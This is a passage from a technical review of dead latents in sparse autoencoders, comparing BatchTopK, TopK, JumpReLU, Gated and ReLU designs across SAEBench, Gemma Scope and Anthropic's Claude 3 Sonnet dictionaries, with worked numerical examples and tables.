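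BatchTopK therefore helps latents that narrowly miss the top k on inputs with many strong activations, and hurts latents that are active mainly where all the activations are weak. This improves reconstruction. If the decoder directions were orthogonal unit vectors and each pre-activation were the input's exact component along its direction, leaving out a latent with pre-activation $p$ would add $p^2$ to the squared error. The best six activations to keep would then be the six largest in the batch. In the example, the total error from latents 1 to 4 falls from 7.60 to 3.68 although just as many latents are silent, so better reconstruction is not evidence of fewer dead latents.

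Latent 5 is inactive under both rules because its pre-activation is never positive. The batch contains twelve positive pre-activations, all from other latents, so latent 5 would not be selected even with $k = 4$, which allows twelve activations across the batch.

Pooling may also make some dead latents harder to revive. AuxK can train latent 4 on the error left over from input C, where its pre-activation is positive. To become active again on that input, latent 4 only has to rank second under TopK, but under BatchTopK it has to reach the batch-wide cut-off, which is 1.8 in this example.

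BatchTopK compares pre-activations across inputs, so longer activation vectors, which tend to produce larger pre-activations, get more of the batch's places. OpenAI removed this effect by scaling every vector to unit length. Karvonen and colleagues divided all activations by a single constant, which preserves the relative differences in length between inputs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, discarded activations more than ten times the reference length, which should at least stop a few extreme tokens from using up a batch's places.

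### The original experiments

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small (layer 8) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12). The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384. They set $k$ to 16, 32 or 64 and trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096. The TopK and BatchTopK runs used the same AuxK loss, and the JumpReLU runs had no auxiliary loss.

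At $k = 32$, BatchTopK generally reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than TopK across the four widths, and GPT-2 predicted text better from BatchTopK's reconstructions. BatchTopK also outperformed TopK on Gemma. It outperformed JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 at every sparsity level. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but only at $k = 16$ did it degrade the model's predictions less.

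The study reports no dead counts for any of the three architectures. They would have been useful for comparing TopK and BatchTopK, which had the same auxiliary loss, data and widths. The usual window of 10 million tokens would have been long enough, since even in the widest dictionary, at $k = 32$, the average latent activates about 13,000 times in that window. A difference in dead counts between BatchTopK and JumpReLU would have been harder to interpret, because of the two only BatchTopK had AuxK.

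### One threshold for every batch

After training, BatchTopK replaces each batch's own cut-off with a fixed threshold $\theta$, the average of the cut-offs from many batches. Implementations can estimate this average during training. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, start tracking the threshold after 1,000 steps, with a decay factor of 0.999. If this is a standard exponential moving average, it covers roughly the last 1,000 batches, or 2 million tokens at their batch size of 2,048.

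A latent that was live in training can die at this point. The batch in the example has a cut-off of 1.8. If a second batch has a cut-off of 2.6, the threshold $\theta$ becomes 2.2, which is above latent 3's value of 2.1 on input A. If latent 3 never exceeds 2.1 on any other input, it was live in training but is dead afterwards. A latent that was dead in training can also become live, if its activations exceed $\theta$ only in batches where the cut-off was higher than those activations.

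With large, well-shuffled batches, this should affect very few latents. If the number of latents above a fixed threshold has a mean of 32 per input and a standard deviation of 20, the total over a batch of 4,096 independent inputs varies by only about 1%, and the cut-off probably varies by a similar amount or less. A latent would then stop firing only if its highest pre-activation were within about 1% of $\theta$. Small batches, or text unlike the training data, would make the problem worse. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure how many latents change from live to dead or from dead to live.

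The same conversion is riskier for TopK, whose cut-off differs from one input to the next. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* that SAEBench's TopK dictionaries come with a threshold equal to the average of the $k$-th largest pre-activation over many tokens. In the example, the second-largest values are 2.6, 1.9 and 0.7, which gives a threshold of 1.73. This threshold activates the same six entries as BatchTopK, so latent 4 becomes dead and latent 3 is no longer dead. The dead count of a TopK dictionary can therefore depend on whether the researcher uses exact top-$k$ selection or the threshold. Yin and colleagues used exact top-$k$ selection when they evaluated these dictionaries.

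### Dead latents in the SAEBench dictionaries

SAEBench controls more variables than most comparisons do. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE architectures at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, and initialized each decoder as the transpose of its encoder. They found this initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but they don't report the size of its effect or dead rates by architecture.

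Yin and colleagues used the released ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries as starting points for a new design. They counted the latents in each dictionary that activated at least once in 4.1 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of latents that never activated.

| Model and width | Target L0 | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 16,384 | 20 | – | 59.1 | 1.4 |
| | 80 | 26.0 | 48.7 | 0.7 |
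| | 320 | 25.3 | 73.9 | 53.7 |
| Pythia-160M, 65,536 | 20 | – | 78.0 | 9.7 |
| | 80 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 20.4 |
| | 320 | 30.0 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 20 | – | 28.1 | 2.7 |
| | 80 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| | 320 | 21.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 20 | – | 49.2 | 12.7 |
| | 80 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 10.2 |
| | 320 | 25.8 | 29.0 | 13.4 |

The ReLU dictionaries missed their L0 targets, sometimes by a wide margin (401 instead of 320 for the narrower Gemma one), so their rows are only roughly comparable. The test text also introduces error, because Karvonen and colleagues trained on the Pile, which includes code and scientific papers, while Yin and colleagues tested on web pages. A latent for a programming construct could look dead for that reason alone. But neither this difference nor the length of the test is likely to explain the largest figures. At an L0 of 80, the average latent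 in the wider dictionaries would activate 5,000 times in the test, yet three-quarters of the JumpReLU latents on Pythia never activated.

All these dictionaries started from the transpose initialisation, so that initialisation alone can't be enough to keep latents alive. TopK mostly has far fewer dead latents than JumpReLU, but this may be because the standard TopK recipe includes the auxiliary loss AuxK. Ghosh and colleagues, who follow SAEBench's settings, list AuxK for BatchTopK but no such loss for JumpReLU.

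SAEBench's TopK dictionaries subtract the shared bias before encoding, so a change in the bias can still revive a latent whose own weights have stopped changing. According to Yin and colleagues, the JumpReLU dictionaries encode the raw activation. A JumpReLU latent that stays well below its threshold on every input therefore cannot revive, because neither its own parameters nor its inputs change. This does not always lead to a high dead rate. On Gemma at 16,384 latents and an L0 of 320, JumpReLU had slightly fewer dead latents than TopK.

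Between a fifth and a third of the ReLU latents were dead at every width, and this share barely changed with sparsity. This is puzzling because Karvonen and colleagues had adopted the recipe from Anthropic's April 2024 update, where fewer than 1% of latents were dead. Some of the gap may come from the mismatched test text. On the same text, Yin and colleagues found no dead latents in two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a ReLU one of 24,576 latents and OpenAI's TopK one of 32,768. A recipe that works on one model may not work on another.

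At a target L0 of 640, more than 90% of latents were dead in the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents on Pythia. At the larger width, only 2.6% of the TopK latents (about 1,700) and 1.7% of the JumpReLU latents (about 1,100) activated. Pythia's activations have only 768 dimensions, so with 640 latents active at once, a dictionary not much larger than the activation space can reconstruct nearly everything, and little error remains for further latents to learn from. This outweighs the reduced competition that should come with a larger $k$, which left fewer dead latents in the embedding SAEs of *Explanations that Transfer*. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 29% of its TopK latents and 42% of its JumpReLU latents were dead at the larger width and the same target L0. Both Pythia dictionaries preserved the model's predictions almost perfectly, so measuring reconstruction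 alone would not have revealed the dead latents.

Yin and colleagues also found that reviving dead latents can do little to improve reconstruction. They fine-tuned the encoder and decoder of a JumpReLU dictionary on Pythia with 4,096 latents, 19% of them dead. The fine-tuning used 20 million tokens, a fixed smooth approximation of JumpReLU and an auxiliary loss similar to AuxK. The dead share fell to 0.1%, but the reconstruction error fell by less than 1%. They applied their full method, which also trains the activation function, to a dictionary four times as wide at about the same L0. It left 58% of latents dead, almost the same share as before. The auxiliary loss may need more than 20 million tokens to revive that many.

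Whether a dictionary should have no dead latents depends partly on its width. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list five requirements for a good dictionary, including that it has no dead latents and no duplicates. They argue that when a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, either some latents will go unused or several will represent the same concept. Forcing every latent to activate would then only replace dead latents with redundant ones. But nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains, so a high dead rate doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is too wide.

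### How dead latents can distort other scores

Dead latents can make an SAE look better than it is. One of SAEBench's tests measures feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a more general one on some inputs. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, the SAE can save an activation by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then activates on most words that start with S but unpredictably misses some.

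In the project's first post, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in TopK and JumpReLU ones. They concluded that the field's move to the newer designs had made absorption significantly worse, but also mentioned that their ReLU SAEs had many dead latents. For the 2025 release, they switched from the *Towards Monosemanticity* ReLU training recipe to Anthropic's April 2024 one, and ReLU SAEs then had the most absorption. They believe the high share of dead latents had made absorption look low in the earlier ReLU SAEs.

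This explanation is plausible because absorption requires a live specific latent. If the latent for "short" is dead, the general latent has to activate on "short" or the SAE loses that information. Absorption also worsened with width in nearly every architecture they tested, and a wide dictionary with many dead latents is effectively a narrower one. But the evidence is indirect, because the new recipe changed several things at once, and they did not vary the dead rate on its own or publish the earlier dead rates.

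The retrained suite may still have a milder form of the problem. Yin and colleagues count about 15,900 live latents in the 65,536-latent JumpReLU dictionary on Pythia at an L0 of 80, slightly fewer than in a fully live dictionary of 16,384. On Gemma at the same L0, quadrupling the JumpReLU dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents only triples the number of live latents. Architectures compared at equal nominal width can therefore have different numbers of live latents.

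In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents seem to have had the opposite effect and lowered a score. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, generally recovered the known features of the artificial data best. Their scores dropped at low L0, apparently because of dead latents rather than the nested design. On real activations, Matryoshka SAEs show much less absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at the same L0 of 40.

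Other scores exclude dead latents. In SAEBench's interpretability test, a language model describes latents from examples of text that activates them, then predicts where they activate. The test samples 1,000 latents that are not dead, so a dictionary with 98% dead latents can score as well as one with none.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU side by side

Yin and colleagues did not include BatchTopK, so their figures can't show whether it keeps more latents alive than TopK or JumpReLU. Newer studies train both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but they mostly compare properties other than dead latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses SAEs trained on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. The two designs behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a known concept.

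The suggested reason is that each JumpReLU latent can stay near its own correct threshold. This could matter for dead latents too. In the batch of three inputs, latent 4 never exceeds 0.7, so BatchTopK's common cut-off of 1.8 excludes it. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would keep it active on input C. This helps only if training finds that threshold before the latent goes silent, because a JumpReLU latent far below its threshold gets no gradient.

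Ghosh and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents and L0 targets of 80 and 160. They also trained the 65,536-latent SAEs on Qwen3-8B. The training data ranged from 5 million to 500 million tokens, and they evaluated the SAEs with SAEBench's tests. None of those tests measures dead latents, and the main results don't include dead latent counts.

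They mainly asked how much data an SAE needs, and dead latents could affect part of the answer. They counted a latent as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single latent in the 500-million-token SAE. On Gemma, after 5 million tokens, 28% of latents in a ReLU SAE met this standard, but only 2% in a BatchTopK SAE did. After 50 million tokens, the figures were 47% and 29%.

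Some of the reproduced ReLU latents may never have learned anything. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same random weights. If so, a latent that died early in both runs would still point in nearly its starting direction and count as reproduced. More than a fifth of the latents in SAEBench's ReLU dictionaries on Gemma were dead, so the effect could be large. It should be smaller for BatchTopK, because AuxK keeps changing the weights of dead latents. Repeating the comparison with only live latents would show how much of the ReLU advantage remains.

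## JumpReLU without a revival loss: Google DeepMind's Gemma dictionaries and their successors

In SAEBench's JumpReLU dictionaries, the share of dead latents ranged from under 1% to over 98%, depending on the language model, width and sparsity. Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU recipe from July 2024 also had no loss for reviving latents, yet Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their 131,072-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B. DeepMind later used much the same recipe for two public suites, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents, but did not publish the share of dead latents for either.

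### Training the thresholds

The JumpReLU loss has two terms,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. An active latent costs the same however strongly it activates, so this L0 penalty doesn't shrink activations as an L1 penalty does. But a count changes only in jumps, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the thresholds almost everywhere.

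The average loss over all possible inputs does change smoothly. If the threshold $\theta_i$ rises slightly, latent $i$ switches off on the few inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. Each of these inputs saves $\lambda$ but loses the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[B_i \mid p_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\bigr)\,\rho_i(\theta_i), \qquad B_i = 2\theta_i\,(v_i \cdot e_i) - \theta_i^2.$$

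Here $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation, and $e_i$ is the error that the other latents leave. $B_i$ is how much the squared error falls when the latent switches on at exactly its threshold, for a decoder direction of length one. Training lowers the threshold if $B_i$ exceeds $\lambda$ and raises it otherwise.

Almost no input lands exactly on the threshold, so training uses the inputs that land near it. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the estimated gradient is

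$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{|p_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \frac{B_i - \lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

This straight-through estimator keeps the real jump in the forward pass and replaces the jump's derivative with a narrow rectangle of width $\varepsilon$ in the backward pass. DeepMind scales the activations to a mean squared length of one and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. A wider rectangle makes the gradient estimate more biased but less noisy. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports from tuning runs for DeepMind's first public suite that thresholds can fail to train at all if the rectangle is too narrow, which leaves SAEs that aren't sparse.

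The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights get their gradients from the reconstruction error alone. This removes the L1 pressure that Anthropic had blamed for early deaths in ReLU autoencoders.

### Latents far below their thresholds

A rough calculation shows where a threshold might settle. If a latent's pre-activation is exactly the value that minimizes reconstruction error, then $v_i \cdot e_i = \theta_i$ at the threshold and the benefit is $\theta_i^2$. This equals the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ when $\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 6 \times 10^{-4}$, one of the values DeepMind used, the threshold would be about 0.024 and the band would run from 0.0235 to 0.0245.

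Suppose a latent with this threshold never has a pre-activation above 0.0238. It never fires, but its largest pre-activations fall inside the band, so its threshold still gets a gradient. If activating the latent would reduce the error by more than $\lambda$, the threshold falls and the latent revives. If not, the threshold rises until those pre-activations are outside the band.

Now suppose the latent's pre-activations never exceed 0.020. Its threshold, encoder direction, encoder bias and decoder direction then get no gradient.

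Only the shared bias can then revive the latent. DeepMind's recipe subtracts this bias before encoding during training, but SAEBench's JumpReLU dictionaries don't. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that subtracting the bias either left overall performance unchanged or improved it slightly, but they don't report the effect on dead latents.

### Why most latents may stay alive

If a latent that falls well below its threshold is hard to revive, DeepMind's low dead rate must mean that few latents fall that far. Small initial thresholds are a plausible reason, but this is an inference because the JumpReLU paper doesn't report dead rates for different initial values.

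Every threshold starts at 0.001, and every encoder direction starts as a unit-length copy of its decoder direction. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions. If the activations were spread evenly around zero, the pre-activation of a random direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.017 and would exceed 0.001 on 48% of inputs. About 62,000 of the 131,072 latents would then be active on each input at the start, compared with 70 in a TopK dictionary with $k = 70$. Nearly every JumpReLU latent would therefore get gradients from the first batch, while TopK latents compete for 70 places on each input from the start.

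The thresholds also rise slowly. DeepMind increases $\lambda$ from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, and trains the logarithm of each threshold. At a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, Adam typically changes that logarithm by at most about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ per step. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.024 would then take about 45,000 steps, or 186 million tokens. A typical encoder weight starts with a magnitude of about 0.017 and could change by that much in 240 steps. A latent therefore has time to learn a useful direction while it is still active on many inputs.

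Two features of the recipe count against this explanation. First, DeepMind starts the shared bias at zero, whereas OpenAI started it at the mean or median of the data. Real activations aren't spread evenly around zero, and if they all had a large component in common, many latents would be negative on almost every input until the bias adjusted. Second, the initial reconstruction is far too large. With encoder and decoder directions of length one, the 62,000 active latents sum to about $n/2d$, or 18, times the input. The first gradients would therefore weaken most active latents, and some might stop firing before the reconstruction reached the right size.

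### Three designs on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs trained on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the outputs of the MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer) at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. Each encoder started as the transpose of its decoder. The TopK SAEs used AuxK with 512 places, while the JumpReLU SAEs used neither an auxiliary loss nor resampling.

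JumpReLU and TopK SAEs "consistently have few dead features", according to the paper, which plots their dead rates but gives no percentages. A Gated SAE trained with its original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, or some 52,000, despite resampling. The researchers left this design out of the layer 20 plot.

The length of the test is unlikely to have distorted these results. At an L0 of 70, the average latent would activate about 5,500 times in about 10.2 million tokens, so a latent would have to activate thousands of times less often than average to look dead by chance.

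JumpReLU therefore worked without the auxiliary loss that TopK used, at least on this model. It is unclear how much TopK needed that loss here, because the paper compares TopK SAEs with and without AuxK only on reconstruction, where AuxK helped slightly. Either few latents died without it, or the dead ones made little difference to reconstruction.

The result doesn't hold for JumpReLU in general. SAEBench's JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from the same family, had 33% dead latents at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 80. On Pythia-160M, the figure was 76%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention very similar results from preliminary experiments on Pythia models, but these concern reconstruction and interpretability, not dead latents.

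DeepMind trained on 16 times as many tokens, but a longer run can revive a latent that no longer gets any gradient only if the shared bias moves. Subtracting that bias may therefore matter more than the paper's ablation suggests. SAEBench also trained towards a target L0, and Yin and colleagues tested its dictionaries on text unlike the training data. No experiment has separated these differences from the effect of the language model.

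### Gated SAEs with a different loss

The Gated SAEs in this comparison show how much the loss can matter. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had introduced the design three months before JumpReLU. A Gated SAE calculates a gate value $a_i$ and a strength $m_i$ for each latent:

$$z_i = H(a_i)\,\text{ReLU}(m_i), \qquad a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + c_i, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + c_i'.$$

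Both calculations use the same encoder direction $w_i$, but each has its own scale and bias. Sharing the direction makes a Gated SAE mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, although the two train differently.

The step function $H$ passes no gradient to the gate. The original loss therefore applies an L1 penalty to the gate's positive values and adds a second reconstruction made from those values:

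$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(a_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert^2.$$

The third term is an auxiliary loss, but it doesn't revive dead latents. If a latent's gate value is negative on every input, the latent contributes nothing to any of the three terms and gets no gradient. Resampling was the only remedy in this version.

For the comparison with JumpReLU, DeepMind also trained Gated SAEs with a penalty that multiplies each gate value by the length of the latent's decoder direction. These SAEs no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents, and their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction stayed similar. The activation function and the encoder were unchanged, so the architecture can't explain why resampling became unnecessary.

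The new penalty alone can't explain it either, because the two penalties are identical when every decoder direction has length one, as the original recipe required. The new recipe dropped that requirement, started the decoder directions at a length of 0.1, and let the third term train the decoder, which the original loss had prevented. DeepMind didn't test these changes separately.

The shorter starting length might have helped by making the first reconstructions smaller. If the encoder starts as an exact copy of the decoder, both have a length of 0.1, and the first reconstruction is about 0.18 times the input, compared with 18 times at length one. The early gradients then strengthen active latents instead of weakening them. But JumpReLU also started with directions of length one and still had few dead latents, so reconstructions that start too large don't kill latents by themselves. They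 may do so when combined with an L1 penalty, which also pushes activations down.

### How much the layer matters

The original Gated paper gives far more detailed counts of dead latents than the JumpReLU paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents and ReLU SAEs with 196,608 on the earlier Gemma 7B, using resampling for both. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of dead latents across the settings they list.

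| Activations | SAE | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Gated | 0–64 | 0–36 | 0–45 | 66–71 |
| | ReLU | 61–95 | 1–95 | 0–97 | 97–99 |
| MLP outputs | Gated | 1–12 | 0–23 | 0–54 | 94–96 |
| | ReLU | 5–97 | 15–90 | 1–58 | 98–99 |
| Attention outputs | Gated | 2–7 | 3–37 | 0–34 | 23–43 |
| | ReLU | 0–3 | 1–7 | 3–21 | 64–95 |

At layer 27, no setting gave a low dead rate for either design. The same Gated recipe left almost no latents dead on the MLP outputs of layer 20 in most runs, but at least 94% dead on those of layer 27. The activations used for training therefore had a large effect on the dead rate, even within one language model. The JumpReLU comparison used a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and went no deeper than layer 31 of 42, so it didn't test JumpReLU on activations this close to the output.

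Elsewhere, the dead rate varied widely with the penalty, and sometimes for no listed reason. Two Gated SAEs on layer 6's residual stream had the same width, learning rate and penalty, but 64% of latents were dead in one and 15% in the other. The researchers concluded that latent death is "unpredictable". On Pythia-2.8B's residual stream, they cut their dictionaries to a quarter of the usual width because so many latents had died in early runs.

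Dead latents were again hard to detect from other scores. One Gated SAE on the MLP outputs of layer 27 had only about 5,100 live latents, yet it recovered 99% of the language model's performance by the paper's main measure. That measure compares the SAE with setting this layer's MLP outputs to zero, which raises the model's loss from 2.5 to 26. An SAE can therefore score 99% while still raising the loss by 0.22.

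### Gemma Scope

DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. The main release has more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and there are more than 2,000 SAEs including versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. The training recipe is nearly identical to the JumpReLU paper's, with the same initial thresholds and band and no loss for dead latents.

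Lieberum and colleagues do not report a dead rate at any width, and neither do the papers on the two later JumpReLU suites. The table shows the published information on how often latents activate in each suite.

| Suite | Widths | Training tokens per SAE | Published activation frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | 16,384 | 4 billion | Histogram over 20.5 million tokens |
| | 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion | Histograms over 20.5 million tokens |
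| | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | About 16,000 to 1 million | Not given | Distributions over 51.2 million tokens |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | About 16,000 and 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | None |

The Gemma Scope histograms come from SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Most latents activated less often as width increased, as expected, but the histograms don't show how many never activated.

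The million-latent dictionaries would be a useful test of whether JumpReLU works without a revival loss at scale. They had about 15,000 training tokens per latent, a quarter as many as the 131,072-latent dictionaries but six times as many as OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary. If latents need to activate often over a long period to become established, the widest dictionaries should have the most dead latents.

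Gemma Scope also includes JumpReLU transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Because the input and output are different spaces, Lieberum and colleagues neither copied the decoder into the encoder nor subtracted a shared bias before encoding. The transcoders therefore lack two of the features that might keep latents alive. Comparing their dead counts with those of the MLP SAEs could show whether that matters, but the researchers give no dead counts for either. They do report that the transcoders damaged the language model's predictions more than the SAEs did at the same sparsity, and they suggest several possible causes, including training details.

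### Dead latents next to live ones

A later study, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), did find some dead latents in Gemma Scope while investigating whether SAEs use many latents to represent a single feature that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE could cover the circle with many latents that each activate on a short arc, in which case neighbouring latents would have almost parallel decoder directions.

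They measured how closely each decoder direction matched its nearest neighbour in SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had no near-duplicate, but in some SAEs between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In one of these SAEs, which had 262,144 latents and an L0 of 121, every such latent they investigated had a nearest neighbour that was dead over more than 250 million tokens.

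These neighbours were almost certainly not just rarely active. The average latent in this dictionary would activate about 115,000 times in 250 million tokens, and even a latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens would be expected to activate 25 times.

Many of the live latents in these pairs activate on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the SAE may have begun to cover a continuous feature with several latents, until two came so close together that training silenced one to reduce L0. The penalty does favour this, because replacing two parallel latents that each activate at 0.1 with a single latent at 0.2 gives the same reconstruction and lowers the penalty by $\lambda$.

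The lack of a revival loss would explain why the dead latent persists. Once the latent is far enough below its threshold, its weights stop changing, so it keeps the direction it had when it died. AuxK would have trained it on the remaining error and probably changed its direction. Dead latents with a live near-duplicate may therefore be more common in recipes without such a loss, though nobody has made that comparison.

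The finding doesn't give a dead rate for the dictionary. Even 100 dead neighbours would be only 0.04% of its latents, and the method misses dead latents that have no near-duplicate. The same paper allows a rough upper limit on the dead rate in two narrower Gemma Scope dictionaries. It ranks their latents by how often they activate and fits a curve to ranks 100 to 10,000, so each dictionary must have at least 10,000 live latents. That means at most 39% are dead in the dictionary of about 16,000 latents and at most 69% in the one of about 32,000, though the true figures could be far lower.

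### Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 dictionaries

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the initial threshold and the width of the band at 0.001, and again describes no loss for dead latents. But it changes the sparsity penalty in ways that could affect how many latents die.

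The new penalty grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a target. It still raises thresholds when too many latents are active, but it now lowers them when too few are, so latents just below their thresholds can revive more easily. Latents outside the band still get no gradient. The penalty also takes 50,000 steps to reach full strength, five times as long as in the first suite, which gives latents more time to develop before then.

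A second penalty targets latents that activate very often. In the original JumpReLU experiments, up to 0.06% of latents, or about 79 in a dictionary of 131,072, activated on more than a tenth of tokens. Together, these would account for an average of about eight or more activations per token. With an aggressive version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents that activated this often. If L0 stays at its target, other latents have to activate more often, which might keep some of them alive.

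The suite also uses Matryoshka training, which could instead increase the number of dead latents, since Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* seemed to suffer from them at low L0. Some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have a target L0 of only 10.

DeepMind made the SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by fine-tuning the base models' SAEs on chat data. A latent that was dead in the base SAE starts with the same weights and threshold, so it will probably stay dead unless chat text produces much larger pre-activations for it. Latents for material that rarely appears in chats could also die. The dead rate would therefore have to be measured separately for the chat SAEs.

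*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained outside Google on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training used the same bandwidth as DeepMind's, a learning rate nearly three times as high, and a target L0 of 80 or 160. The penalty reached full strength after 2,000 steps (about 41 million tokens). The paper gives no count of dead latents, so it is unclear how many of the millions of features in its title are live latents.

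In the suite, the SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on the attention outputs of layer 2 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained unusually little of the variation in the activations, at both sparsity levels. He and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary splits features too finely at this layer. Most of their latents may also have died, as happened in SAEBench's JumpReLU dictionaries of the same width on Pythia. Counting the live latents would help distinguish the two explanations.

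Qwen3 would also be a good model for testing JumpReLU without a revival loss, because *Size Doesn't Matter* found that most TopK latents died on Qwen3-8B without an auxiliary loss. He et al. trained 65,000-latent JumpReLU SAEs on the first nine layers of the instruction-tuned version, but they don't evaluate them in their paper.

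## Anthropic's move from ReLU to JumpReLU with a loss on silent latents

Most of the latents in Anthropic's widest ReLU dictionary were dead. In January 2025, Anthropic switched to JumpReLU and added a small loss that pushes the pre-activations of silent latents back up. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe has no way to revive a latent whose pre-activations have fallen well below its threshold.

### The ReLU dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet

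In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. At the end of training, they counted a latent as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. The live counts in the table are calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
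|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many live ones. OpenAI's dictionary on GPT-4 was half as wide and had more live latents, about 15.6 million. Fewer than 300 latents were active per token in the Sonnet dictionaries, so the average latent in the widest one could activate up to 89 times in the test. Rare latents that didn't activate in the sample therefore probably account for only a small part of the 65%.

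The dictionaries seem to have missed some rare concepts because of their dead latents. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had their own latent. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to this chance roughly overlapped for the three dictionaries.

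By this rule, the widest dictionary covers concepts down to a frequency of about one in 12 million, and if all its latents were live, it might cover concepts three times rarer. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Several broader latents can together represent a concept that has no latent of its own, so the reconstruction doesn't necessarily lose it entirely.

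### Possible causes of the dead latents

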